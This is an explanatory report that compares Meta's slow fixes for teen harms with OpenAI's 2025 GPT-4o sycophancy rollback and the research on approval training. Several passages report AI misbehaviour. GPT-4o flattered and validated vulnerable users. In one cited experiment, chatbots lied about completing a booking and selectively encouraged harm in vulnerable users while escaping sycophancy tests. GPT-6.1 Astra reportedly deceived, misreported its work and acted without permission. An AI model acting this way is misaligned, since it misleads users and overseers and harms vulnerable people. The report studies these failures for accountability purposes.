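An independent auditor will review Meta's compliance every year for five years. Meta and a committee of up to six attorneys general's offices choose the auditor, who can examine raw data and internal documents and interview staff. If the auditor finds a serious weakness, Meta must write a plan to correct it, but the auditor's recommendations are otherwise not binding. Jeff Allen of the Integrity Institute, a nonprofit, told Bansal and Hendrix that the states would apparently have to keep the reports confidential. If so, outsiders would have no data to check a claim of success, much as with YouTube's 70% figure.

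All of these protections depend on Meta knowing who is under 18. EFF (2026), a digital-rights group, quotes the error rates the settlement permits for Meta's own methods of estimating age. After one year, Meta may mistake up to 14% of users aged 16 and 17 for adults, and up to 7% of those aged 13 to 15. After two years, the limits fall to 10% and 5%. Teenagers mistaken for adults could have accounts with none of the restrictions, and these rates exclude teenagers who deliberately evade the checks. EFF's main objection is that the settlement sets no limit on how many adults Meta may treat as children.

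### What stays the same

The personalized feed and autoplay both stay on by default. Teenagers can ask for a feed without personalized recommendations, parents can require one, and either can switch autoplay off. The published terms don't cover infinite scroll, which loads new posts for as long as someone keeps scrolling. They also don't change what the ranking system maximizes, so during the permitted two hours it can still favour the posts that best hold a teenager's attention.

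The default setting matters a great deal. Far more people in that test kept the counts hidden when this was the default than when they had to choose it. Teenagers will get a reminder about the non-personalized feed, which should help somewhat. But PBS reports that very few teenagers used an earlier prompt to "take a break" when Instagram introduced it, and a lawyer for the states pressed Adam Mosseri, Instagram's head, about that prompt at the trial.

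The settlement only partly removes the cause of metric gaming. It limits how much of the feed some users can see, for some hours and in most of the United States. A teenager who would otherwise scroll for three hours loses the third hour, but one who scrolls for 90 minutes sees the same ranking as before, with more interruptions. A time limit does have one advantage over a new ranking formula, because Meta can't satisfy it by finding another way to keep teenagers on the app longer.

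### How critics and defenders judge the deal

Supporters value the strict defaults and the precedent. Holly Grosshans of Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, said in *Are the Meta Settlement Terms a Win for Kids* (Jackson, 2026) that the deal was imperfect but included many protections her organisation had sought for years. The group's chief executive, James Steyer, called it "proof that the prospect of paying real money works". The timing partly supports him, because Meta accepted a daily limit that teenagers can't switch off only after it had lost two jury verdicts and a third trial had begun. But Meta had already introduced some protections without being ordered to, including Teen Accounts in 2024.

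Josh Golin, who runs the child-safety group Fairplay, called the settlement "a watershed moment" in the Massachusetts announcement, but told PBS he was disappointed that it did not turn recommendation algorithms off by default. Meetali Jain of Tech Justice Law criticized the deal for relying on parents to police products that companies should have made safe. Béjar wanted Meta to have to show results. He proposed that someone independent measure the harm young people experience, because a company can make every listed change without reducing the rate of unwanted advances.

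Other critics think the deal went too far or reached its goals the wrong way. AEI complains that Meta pays too little for its size, that age checks threaten privacy and anonymity, that the government could never have passed some of these rules as laws, and that the settlement amounts to "regulatory capture via litigation". The third complaint rests on the First Amendment, which limits how far the American government can regulate speech. A company can agree to limits that a legislature might not be able to impose, so the settlement leaves open whether these rules would be constitutional as laws. If YouTube or TikTok refuses to join and a state tries to impose the same terms by law, a court may have to decide.

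The guaranteed payments average $1.27 billion a year. European law allows fines of up to 6% of a company's annual turnover, or about $13 billion for Meta, according to TechCentral.ie's *Meta bows to EU pressure, pledges two-click reporting of illegal content*. That implies turnover of roughly $217 billion, so the average payment is about 0.6% of Meta's annual turnover. Shareholders will barely notice such a cost, and the limits on teenagers' use may matter more to the business than the payments.

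### European action on addictive design

The European Commission objects to features that the American settlement leaves in place, but it has not reached a final decision. It opened its investigation in May 2024 under the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks they create. On 10 July 2026 it announced a preliminary finding that Instagram and Facebook violate the act through addictive design. MediaPost's *EU Commission Report Finds Instagram, Facebook Violate Digital Services Act* (2026) lists the features at issue as infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and personalized recommendations.

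The European Commission's finding against Meta is preliminary, and a company can respond to such a finding before the Commission decides. Meta has to change key features or risk a fine, according to NL Times' *Addictive design* (2026). Headlines such as Euronews' *EU demands Facebook and Instagram dismantle 'addictive' design features* (2026) make this sound more final than it is. In December 2026 the case was still open and Meta disputed the allegations.

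A simpler case gives some idea of how long this may take. In October 2025 the Commission provisionally found that Meta might be breaking the same law, partly because it made illegal content too hard to report. About 14 months later Meta promised to cut reporting from between 11 and 20 clicks to two, and had four months to do so. If the case on addictive design moved at the same speed, Meta would make commitments in about September 2027. It will probably take longer, because Meta loses little by shortening a reporting form, while a less personalized feed would probably reduce use, as chronological feeds did in the 2020 election experiments.

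### From internal finding to enforceable change

The table shows the time from each piece of internal evidence to 26 August 2026, when the first court approved the settlement. It gives a range where only the year of the evidence is known.

| Internal evidence | When Meta had it | Most closely related term | Months to an enforceable change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some girls say Instagram worsens their body image | 2019 | Ban on cosmetic-surgery filters | 80–92 |
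| Hiding like counts leaves overall wellbeing unchanged but may reduce social comparison | 2020 | Like counts hidden by default | 68–80 |
| People report feeling better after a week off Facebook | 2020 | Daily limit and overnight block | 68–80 |
| Many users aged 13 to 15 receive unwanted sexual advances | October 2021 at the latest | Limits on contact from adults; faster answers to reports | 59 |

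These delays are roughly three to six times as long as the 16 to 18 months Facebook took to make its first partial correction for outrage. The periods aren't directly comparable, because these delays end with a court order, while the earlier one ends with a change that Facebook made itself and could reverse, as it later did with political content. Meta also took some voluntary steps during these delays, such as letting users hide like counts. The long delay after the like-count test is easier to defend, because the test's main result was that wellbeing had not changed.

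The legal process accounts for much of the delay. The public learned about the body image research in September 2021, 59 months before the settlement, and the states did not sue until 2023. Compliance will take more time, as Massachusetts expects most of the protections for teenagers within four to six months and the age checks within a year. Counting from the announcement, the first deadline falls between late December 2026 and late February 2027, so the auditor had little to review by the end of 2026. The delay in changing the default use of personalized ranking can't be measured yet, because the settlement leaves that default in place and the Commission has not ruled.

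## Have AI chatbots tuned on user approval followed the same course?

Meta took years to make changes for teenage users that its own research had pointed to. In April 2025, OpenAI took three days to start withdrawing an update that had made ChatGPT flatter users excessively. But the version it restored was also sycophantic, and OpenAI did not offer a better default until August.

### The April 2025 update

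ChatGPT's default model was then GPT-4o, which OpenAI had launched in May 2024 and revised several times. The April revision combined changes to memory, fresher data and a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

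Some invented numbers show how this can happen. Suppose a flattering answer loses 1 point on the main signal and gains 1.5 points on user ratings. With 80% of the weight on the main signal and 20% on user ratings, flattery scores −0.8 + 0.3 = −0.5, so training discourages it. One change cuts the main signal's weight to 65%, which raises the score to about −0.13. A second change of the same size cuts the weight to 50%, and flattery now scores −0.5 + 0.75 = 0.25, so training rewards it. An engineer who tested either change alone would have found that training still discouraged flattery.

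None of the tests OpenAI used for launch decisions measured sycophancy. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with malicious users and high-stakes subjects such as suicide. In the A/B test, people seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI launched the model because of the positive signals from users.

The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Users soon posted examples of the chatbot's flattery. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes a user who told ChatGPT that they had stopped taking medication and were hearing radio signals through the walls. ChatGPT answered, "I'm proud of you for speaking your truth so clearly and powerfully". Late on Sunday OpenAI changed the system prompt, the instructions that precede every conversation. On Monday it began to restore the previous version,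 which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. But long-term satisfaction is still a form of approval, and users can be satisfied for months with a chatbot that misleads them. On 2 May OpenAI made the more important promise to block a launch over a behavioural problem even when the A/B test looked good. It also said it would add tests for sycophancy and sometimes let volunteers try a new version before release.

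### What staff knew before the release

*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Four employees said that users in the A/B test preferred answers from the April version, which staff called HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily. In its own account, OpenAI had mentioned only that users seemed to like it.

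By then, return visits had become an important measure at the company. Nick Turley, who ran ChatGPT, told the reporters that OpenAI had hired an audience measurement firm in early 2023. The decision was controversial because some colleagues didn't see why it mattered whether people used the product.

Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, found that HH too readily prolonged conversations and validated users. Three employees said the team had created a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy. OpenAI, however, had written that sycophancy "wasn't explicitly flagged" in hands-on testing and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style.

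Both accounts could be accurate if staff discussed the problem among themselves but did not name it in their test reports. The employees also spoke months later, when the fault was well known. The difference still affects how the decision looks, because managers can easily overrule a vague complaint about tone, but a channel about sycophancy would mean that staff had identified the fault before the release. Neither account disputes that people whose job was to judge the model's behaviour had doubts, and that good user data outweighed them.

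People knew of the general risk before GPT-4o. A researcher warned of "sycophant models" in 2021, and Anthropic, which makes the competing chatbot Claude, developed a test for sycophancy in 2022. Fortune pointed out that OpenAI's Model Spec, its published description of how its models should behave, already included an instruction not to be sycophantic. In 2020, OpenAI staff also saw emotionally vulnerable people come to depend on Replika, a companion app built on the company's technology. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at OpenAI, told the Times that some harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen".

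OpenAI had also trained on user approval before the April ratings. Schechner, Jin and Hagey (2025) describe the method in a Wall Street Journal report, *Sam Altman's Sprint to Correct OpenAI's Direction and Fend Off Google*. OpenAI had ChatGPT users choose between two answers millions of times a day and trained GPT-4o on their choices, which staff called "local user preference optimization". Early versions trained heavily in this way did not improve much on internal tests of science or reasoning. Some staff warned that overusing the signals could make the model unsafe, but engineers kept relying on them because GPT-4o was so popular.

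Popularity without better test results could be a sign of metric gaming, but people may also reasonably value a warm manner or a clear explanation, which a science test doesn't measure.

The Decoder's *ChatGPT is a sycophant because users couldn’t handle the truth about themselves* reports another explanation, from the former Microsoft executive Mikhail Parakhin. He wrote that when ChatGPT's memory feature was new, people objected so strongly to frank descriptions in their profiles, such as "has narcissistic tendencies", that the developers hid the profiles and trained the model to flatter. He had not worked at OpenAI, according to the article, and nobody there has publicly confirmed his story.

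### The version that came back

The version OpenAI restored, called GG, dated from late March. By 29 April Sam Altman, the chief executive, had written that "the last couple of" updates, which included GG, were too sycophantic. But GG was better than its predecessors at mathematics, science and coding, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI did not want to lose those gains by going back further. The company adjusted GG's system prompt, although it later acknowledged that such changes have less effect than training.

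In March, Altman and other leaders had received a wave of puzzling emails from people who said that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had and was revealing mysteries of the universe to them. Altman asked colleagues to look into it. The emails were evidence of some new behaviour, but they didn't show that flattery was the cause.

GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o on 7 August 2025. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the company had scored GPT-5's answers for sycophancy during training and used the score as a reward signal. On a fixed set of test conversations, the sycophancy score fell from 0.145 to 0.052, a drop of 64%. In early A/B tests, sycophancy was 69% less common for free users and 75% less common for paying users.

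This correction was more fundamental than YouTube's limits on borderline videos, because OpenAI put the penalty into the training objective. But outsiders can't check OpenAI's figures, and OpenAI doesn't say whether it used the same grader to train the model and to evaluate it. If it did, the score could improve because the model had learned what the grader failed to detect. *GPT-5s Are Alive*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, accepted that the improvement was large but warned that training against visible sycophancy may eventually produce a subtler kind.

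Outside testers have found some improvement. Common Sense Media and Stanford psychiatrists found GPT-5 better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems, and an MIT laboratory found it significantly better in simulated crises. GPT-5 still missed harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation.

Many users disliked the change. OpenAI had planned to withdraw GPT-4o completely, but protests led it to restore the model quickly for paying subscribers. The Star's *The day ChatGPT went cold* describes how some users felt they had lost a companion. OpenAI (2026) says some subscribers needed time to move their work to another model and preferred GPT-4o's warmth, and that their feedback shaped the personalities of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2.

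OpenAI finally removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026. Its public reason was that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day. In internal meetings, officials also said the company had found it difficult to contain the model's potential for harm, according to To Vima's *Inside OpenAI's Decision to Kill the AI Model That People Loved*, which carries a Wall Street Journal report. OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* confirms that other companies could still build on the model through OpenAI's programming interface.

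| | Acute fault: the April version | Milder fault: the March version |
|---|---|---|
| Earliest known warning | Testers' doubts before 24 April 2025 | Emails to company leaders, March 2025 |
| Clear detection | 27 April 2025 | Altman's post, by 29 April 2025 |
| Better default model | Earlier version restored, 28–29 April 2025 | GPT-5, 7 August 2025 |
| Time from clear detection to better default | 1–2 days | A little over 3 months |
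| GPT-4o leaves ChatGPT | Not applicable | 13 February 2026 |

If the March emails count as detection, the milder fault went uncorrected for four to five months, until GPT-5 arrived. The acute fault was easier to fix because OpenAI could return to an older version that was ready to use, losing little by doing so. To fix the milder fault, OpenAI had to train a new model or give up abilities it wanted to keep.

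### Does approval reward flattery?

Based on OpenAI's account, approval data is a likely cause of the April fault, but the company had changed several things at once. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) notes that most of the evidence linking sycophancy to training on human feedback is observational and doesn't cleanly separate the possible causes. Experiments that isolate parts of the process have had mixed results.

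Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, most of them at Meta, examined three public collections of human choices between answers (*From Preference Data to Personalization*, 2026). They used an AI grader to score how strongly each answer agreed with the user and to judge whether the agreement was appropriate. The grader matched the majority of human labels on 92% of 299 test items.

| Collection | Preferred answer more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable |
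|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (crowdworkers) | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% |
| Chatbot Arena (users of an open site) | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% |
| Community Alignment (annotators in five countries) | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% |

Ties were the most common result in each collection. Much of the preference for agreement came from cases where the user was right and a good chatbot should agree. The collections differed most when users were wrong. When users made mistaken moral or interpersonal claims, the preferred answer in Chatbot Arena was the more agreeable one 23.4 percentage points more often than it was the less agreeable one. In Community Alignment, it was the less agreeable one slightly more often, by 2.3 points. People therefore don't always reward flattery, and a developer can reduce the problem by choosing whom to ask and how.

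A weak preference can still matter after training. In HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, the more agreeable answer won about 59% of the comparisons that weren't ties. Under the usual formula for reward models, a 59% chance of winning implies a score gap of $\ln(0.59/0.41) \approx 0.36$. Reinforcement learning normally includes a penalty, with weight $\beta$, for moving away from the starting model $\pi_0$. If training finds the ideal balance, the new model $\pi$ chooses between answers $A$ and $B$ with odds of

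$$\frac{\pi(A)}{\pi(B)} = \frac{\pi_0(A)}{\pi_0(B)}\; e^{(r(A)-r(B))/\beta}$$

If the starting model gives the agreeable answer half the time, the trained model gives it 67% of the time with $\beta = 0.5$ and 97% with $\beta = 0.1$. These figures are for the extreme case in which the answers differ in nothing else that the reward model scores. Real training has other signals, and the effect of agreement varies with the question, so the figures illustrate how amplification works but don't estimate its size in ChatGPT.

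Replacing human raters with an AI judge doesn't remove the risk of sycophancy. Bhattacharjee and colleagues searched 3,602 values, such as empathy and supportiveness, for 20 that were likely to make an AI judge favour sycophantic answers. They then trained a small language model with judges that either emphasized or suppressed these values. After 1,000 training steps, inappropriate agreement was 2.95 points higher with the judges that emphasized them. The effect is modest, given that they chose the values to produce it. Values picked at random had effects in both directions.

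Williams, Carroll and colleagues tested thumbs-up training more directly in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024). They started with a small safety-trained model and used other language models to play the users and give ratings. After each round, they trained the model on the conversations with especially good or bad ratings. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. A chatbot with a broken booking tool learned to claim it had booked the ticket, because users rated it badly when it admitted the error. In therapy-style conversations, chatbots learned to encourage drug use or violence when users wanted encouragement.

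The next test made only 2% of the therapy users vulnerable in this way. The chatbot learned to recognize them from their background descriptions and encouraged only them, while it gave the others normal advice. Invented approval rates show why this pays:

| Chatbot's behaviour | Vulnerable users (2%) | Other users (98%) | Average approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candid with everyone | 50% | 70% | 69.6% |
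| Flatters everyone | 90% | 40% | 41.0% |
| Flatters only the vulnerable | 90% | 70% | 70.4% |

An A/B test would show a gain of 0.8 points, and 98% of users would have no reason to complain. Williams and colleagues found that standard sycophancy tests also often failed to flag the trained models. When they mixed ordinary safety examples into the training, the models did better on safety tests but behaved almost as badly in the simulated conversations. Using an AI judge to remove problematic conversations worked somewhat better but sometimes led to subtler manipulation.

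The experiment shows that approval training can produce targeted harm, but not that it has done so in any product. The simulated users were built to reward bad behaviour, and their descriptions hinted at gullibility in ways that may be plainer than the hints real users give. The researchers acknowledge that some of the feedback was unrealistic. Developers also normally train for accuracy and safety alongside approval.

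### What people choose when they can compare

Simulations depend on assumptions about users, so other researchers tested real people. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments with 1,604 participants. In one, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that was either sycophantic or not. Those who used the sycophantic version rated themselves 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its answers 9% higher in quality, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. A company that looked only at those ratings would prefer the sycophantic version.

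*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) describes a later experiment in which 500 people talked briefly with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot. When asked which they would most like to continue with, 54.6% chose the sycophantic one, compared with the third expected by chance. They tended to say that it understood them best, not that it gave the most useful advice.

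Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, found a limit to this preference. They gave GPT-5.4-mini, a small OpenAI model, four sets of instructions. One told it to put accuracy before agreement, one told it to be mildly sycophantic, one told it to be strongly sycophantic, and the last left its ordinary behaviour unchanged. They measured how often each version agreed with users' stated opinions on research questions and how often it answered factual questions correctly when a user repeatedly pushed a wrong answer.

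| Version | Agreed with the user's opinion | Correct under pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy first | 54.8% | 81.9% |
| Ordinary | 71.7% | 59.6% |
| Strongly sycophantic | 89.5% | 8.7% |

They then assigned 200 people to discuss political topics, such as a four-day working week, with one of the four versions. Another 198 used one for advice on emails they had written. People found the accuracy-first version less respectful and less satisfying than any of the others, and trusted it less than the ordinary one. Using it made their emails neither better nor worse. However, adding flattery did not significantly raise ratings above those of the ordinary version.

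This evidence suggests that user approval gives a developer more reason to keep a model's existing sycophancy than to add more. The result is tentative because each study had only about 50 users per version, enough to reliably detect a difference of about 0.56 standard deviations but not a small one. Each participant also saw only one version, whereas OpenAI's paired choices put two answers side by side, which may make a slight difference in warmth easier to notice.

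### How sycophantic are newer models?

Sycophancy extends beyond OpenAI's models. In 2025, Cheng and colleagues tested 11 models from developers including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and DeepSeek, and found that the models affirmed users' actions 50% more than people did. The models also said the writer was not at fault in 51% of a set of Reddit posts where the forum's readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong.

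Personalization may be a newer source of the problem. In their 2026 work, Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models the same questions with and without a description of the person asking. Placing a matching profile just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by 6.97 points, more than twice the effect of their judge-training experiment. Earlier conversation that revealed someone's personality also raised it, even when that person was not the user. Long analytical text on other subjects slightly lowered it, so the length of the context did not explain the increases.

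A chatbot with memory receives similar information before it answers. By May 2025, OpenAI had seen memory worsen sycophancy in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect. Because a profile affects the model while it is in use, cleaning up the training data alone won't fix this. The test used single replies and synthetic users, so it doesn't show how large the effect is for real people who have talked to a chatbot for months.

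These studies used different questions and graders, so they don't show whether chatbots became more or less sycophantic between 2025 and 2026. OpenAI's GPT-5 figures do compare two of its models on the same test, but they predate the warmer personalities of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2.

### Usage targets and advertising

In October 2025, two months after GPT-5's release, Turley declared a "Code Orange" at OpenAI. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that, in his message, Turley said the company faced the greatest competitive pressure it had ever seen and that the safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users. A linked memo set a goal of increasing daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. OpenAI's spokeswoman said the company aimed for "healthy engagement" and tracked return visits as a sign that ChatGPT was useful.

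Altman then declared a "code red" in early December. In his memo, he asked for "better use of user signals", according to Futurism's *Sweating AI Bullets*. Schechner and colleagues' newspaper connected that phrase to the kind of preference data that had made GPT-4o popular. OpenAI still missed its target of one billion weekly users by the end of 2025, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026). It then missed several monthly sales targets as Anthropic gained ground among programmers and businesses. Competition for those customers may discourage flattery, since a company paying for code has little use for a chatbot that praises faulty code.

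Advertising could strengthen the incentive to prolong conversations. A subscriber pays the same monthly fee regardless of use, while each extra hour raises OpenAI's computing costs. A service funded by advertising, such as Facebook or YouTube, can earn more from every visit. In December 2025 most people used ChatGPT for free, and OpenAI had not yet tried to sell advertisements in it, according to an Associated Press report in Newsday. The code red delayed work on advertising so that staff could improve speed, reliability and personalization. OpenAI was therefore setting usage targets before it sold advertisements.

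### Lawsuits and safeguards

Adam Raine, a California teenager, died by suicide in April 2025. He had talked with ChatGPT about suicide since March. ChatGPT sometimes suggested a crisis line but also discouraged him from telling his family. His parents sued OpenAI in August, and the company acknowledged that its safeguards could "degrade" in long conversations. By November OpenAI faced five wrongful-death suits, and in early February 2026 a California judge consolidated 13 cases involving suicides, suicide attempts, mental breakdowns and at least one killing.

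The Times found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. A support group, the Human Line Project, has collected about 300 cases of chatbot-related delusions, most of them involving GPT-4o. GPT-4o was the default model for most ChatGPT users for over a year, so it would appear in many cases even if it were no more dangerous than other models. Some users credit it with helping them, including Brandon Estrella, a marketer in Arizona, who told the Journal that it had talked him out of suicide.

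OpenAI's own research doesn't establish how much harm ChatGPT causes. OpenAI and MIT surveyed more than 4,000 users and followed 981 people for a month. The heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes, but this may be because lonely or distressed people use ChatGPT more. After GPT-5's release, OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of users, or 560,000 of its 800 million weekly users, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. This estimate shows how many vulnerable people ChatGPT reaches but not how many it has made ill, because any population that large includes many people with these conditions.

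OpenAI has added several protections. ChatGPT suggests breaks during long sessions, and the company alerts parents if their children indicate plans to harm themselves. By January 2026 it had introduced software in most markets to predict which users are under 18. An update on 3 October 2025, prepared with more than 170 mental health experts, cut unsatisfactory answers to people in distress by 65–80%, according to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025). These measures address dangerous conversations but do less about ordinary flattery, such as praise for a poor business plan, which is unlikely to trigger a safeguard.

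OpenAI now also lets users choose a personality and adjust its warmth. This accommodates people who want a friendlier tone, and friendliness doesn't have to mean false agreement. But the people most susceptible to flattery may choose the most flattering setting, which could weaken their protection against it.

### Where the two histories match

OpenAI's launch decision closely resembles Facebook's practice of discarding models that lowered engagement too much. Both companies gave usage data more weight than the concerns of staff who had noticed a problem.

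The usage goals after GPT-5 also have a precedent. When Facebook's first "bad for the world" model reduced sessions, its team built a weaker version that didn't. OpenAI similarly found that its safer chatbot connected less well with users, and made later versions warmer. Facebook's team knowingly accepted more objectionable posts, but no public measurement shows that OpenAI accepted more sycophancy.

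OpenAI replaced the milder version of GPT-4o in a little over three months, while Facebook took 16 to 18 months to make its first partial correction for outrage. OpenAI also explained the April failure publicly within about a week, while Facebook's comparable records became public through leaks. One reason OpenAI responded faster is that the fault was easy to see. Anyone could post a screenshot of ChatGPT praising a terrible idea, but a Facebook user could not tell from one angry post that the ranking favoured anger.

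At Facebook, the opposition to repair came largely from policy staff and managers, whereas much of the pressure to bring back GPT-4o came from its users. More than 20,000 of them later signed petitions about its retirement. OpenAI had promised to listen to its users more carefully, and some of them were asking for a model that OpenAI considered harmful to others.

Legal pressure also came much sooner. The states sued Meta four years after Instagram's first slide on body image, while the Raine family sued OpenAI the month GPT-5 appeared. OpenAI had announced its work on sycophancy before that suit, so the suit can't have prompted that work. The plaintiffs' lawyers do claim credit for the retirement of GPT-4o in February 2026, when 13 cases were pending and few people still used the model. The public record doesn't show whether the lawsuits or the low usage mattered more to OpenAI.

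## How far does the social media record apply to AI systems?

OpenAI began withdrawing its flattering version of GPT-4o within days, and supporters of early release can cite this as the process working as intended. The company had already argued for early release in general. OpenAI's *Language model safety and misuse* reports that the company learned far more about safety from releasing models than it could have from research alone, partly because misuse often took different forms from the ones it had feared most. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* sets out the resulting policy, iterative deployment. The company at first held back GPT-2, an early language model, because it expected artificial general intelligence to arrive in a single jump. It now expects a series of steadily more useful systems, with the developer learning from each how to make the next one safe, and so holds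 that deployment "aids rather than opposes safety".

Applied to approval gaming, the argument has four premises:

1. The problem appears in ordinary use while little is at stake.
2. The developer notices it.
3. The developer corrects it before more is at stake.
4. The correction removes the cause as well as the visible symptom.

OpenAI doesn't rely on this argument alone. It tests models before release, says the best time to act is before a risk fully materializes, and expects it may have to limit some future models to trusted users. It also warns that lessons from earlier models are "useful but not definitive" for later ones. But it depends on real-world use to reveal subtle faults, such as a change in tone, and approval gaming is often subtle.

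### Which premises the record tests

The record gives little evidence on whether AI faults will appear while the stakes are low. Facebook introduced MSI to a service with about two billion users, so the side effects appeared at full scale from the start. ChatGPT updates also reach a very large audience at once. The stakes can also rise without a new model. In May 2025 OpenAI wrote that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier, and that the company had not made this use a primary focus.

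The record is mildly encouraging about whether developers notice problems, since staff at both platforms did. But outsiders only know about faults that somebody found, so nobody can say how many went unnoticed. In STVP's *The subtle dangers of AGI* (2024), a recording from Stanford's entrepreneurship programme, the speaker says of TikTok's effect on attention that he doesn't think "we knew to look out for" it. That may excuse the early years of social media, but not a delay that began after Facebook's researchers had written down what they found.

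The main evidence is about how quickly problems are corrected, and Facebook was slow. Whether a delay is too long depends on how fast the stakes are growing. If the stakes double every $T$ months, they grow by a factor of $2^{d/T}$ over a delay of $d$ months. The doubling times below are invented. The delays come from the two histories, and Facebook's is the midpoint of its range.

| Delay after clear detection | Stakes double every 24 months | Stakes double every 6 months |
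|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o's acute fault, 2 days | × 1.00 | × 1.01 |
| GPT-4o's milder fault, 3.3 months | × 1.10 | × 1.46 |
| Outrage at Facebook, 17 months | × 1.63 | × 7.13 |

A developer whose product is changing slowly could take three months to correct a problem without much added risk. But if the problem became twice as serious every six months, a delay as long as Facebook's would make it seven times as serious as when the developer first noticed it.

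The social media record also provides some evidence about whether corrections remove the cause of metric gaming. Most of the platforms' corrections covered only a few subjects or countries, and Meta later reversed one of the largest. But part of this evidence doesn't apply to AI systems. Facebook's engineers could set the weight on angry reactions to zero and know exactly what they had removed, whereas a chatbot's tendency to agree is spread across a neural network, so the developer has to train it away and then test whether the training worked.

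### What favours AI developers

OpenAI restored an older model in about 24 hours, and social media platforms can change a ranking weight just as quickly. Facebook's long delays came from its own decisions. An AI developer that publishes a model's weights (the numbers that define the trained network) can't roll the model back, because anyone with a copy can keep using it.

Subscriptions are a bigger difference, since a subscriber pays the same however long the conversations last. But the company still gains from anything that stops people cancelling. Suppose a service costs $20 a month and 5% of subscribers leave each month. The average subscription then lasts 1/0.05 = 20 months and brings in $400. If a warmer, more flattering model cuts monthly cancellations to 4%, the average rises to 25 months and $500. The company earns 25% more from each subscriber, whether they stayed because the product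 was useful or because they had become attached to it. Business customers are probably a better safeguard, because they can check whether the work is right.

Some users also find flattery annoying, and their complaints exposed the April 2025 update within a weekend. Complaints work best against crude flattery, because people who can't tell that a chatbot is flattering them won't complain about it. Schneier's *AI Chatbots and Trust* discusses a study in which participants rated sycophantic and balanced answers as equally neutral.

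AI developers have faced public doubt earlier than social media companies did. Nathan Sanders, a data scientist who writes about AI and democracy, agreed with this comparison in Marketplace's *What do generative AI and social media have in common*. He thought people should use the lessons of the past two decades.

Developers also have written release rules. Under its launch rule for News Feed, Facebook discarded models that lowered engagement too much, while OpenAI's rules allow it to stop a model because it is dangerous. In August 2026 OpenAI said it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in GPT-6 Astra, a model it was about to release. It expanded safety testing and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI had also paused some training for two weeks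 after its models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for AI developers. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* says that the company held back some larger training runs for longer and restarted a major one on 28 August, once new security requirements were in place.

### The GPT-6.1 Astra decision

The best evidence that such rules can matter is OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to add to ChatGPT and its coding product Codex in October 2026. On 28 September the company's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short in alignment tests, which assess whether a system follows human intent. According to a Reuters report published by CNA, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes did not accurately disclose what it had or hadn't done. It also proceeded with tasks without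 asking permission, and at times tried to use outside tools when that could be unsafe.

OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra was probably expensive. Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* reports that OpenAI announced it a day before its annual developer conference, and calls it a rare case of a major developer shelving a model on safety grounds. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes Jain's general acknowledgment that "for anything regarding safety and alignment, there's a trade-off".

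This is a counterexample to the pattern at Facebook, because OpenAI found the fault before any customer had the model and accepted a delay. In April 2025 it had launched an update despite its testers' doubts, so its practice seems to have improved.

But the case is weaker evidence about approval gaming. Businesses that pay for an AI agent don't want it to exceed its instructions or misreport its work, so these faults threatened sales as well as safety. None of the reports suggests that users preferred GPT-6.1 because of its faults, whereas users in the April 2025 test did prefer the flattering model. OpenAI was also under scrutiny after months of security incidents, and another one would have been very damaging. A harder test of OpenAI's release rules would be a model that scores badly for sycophancy while daily use is rising.

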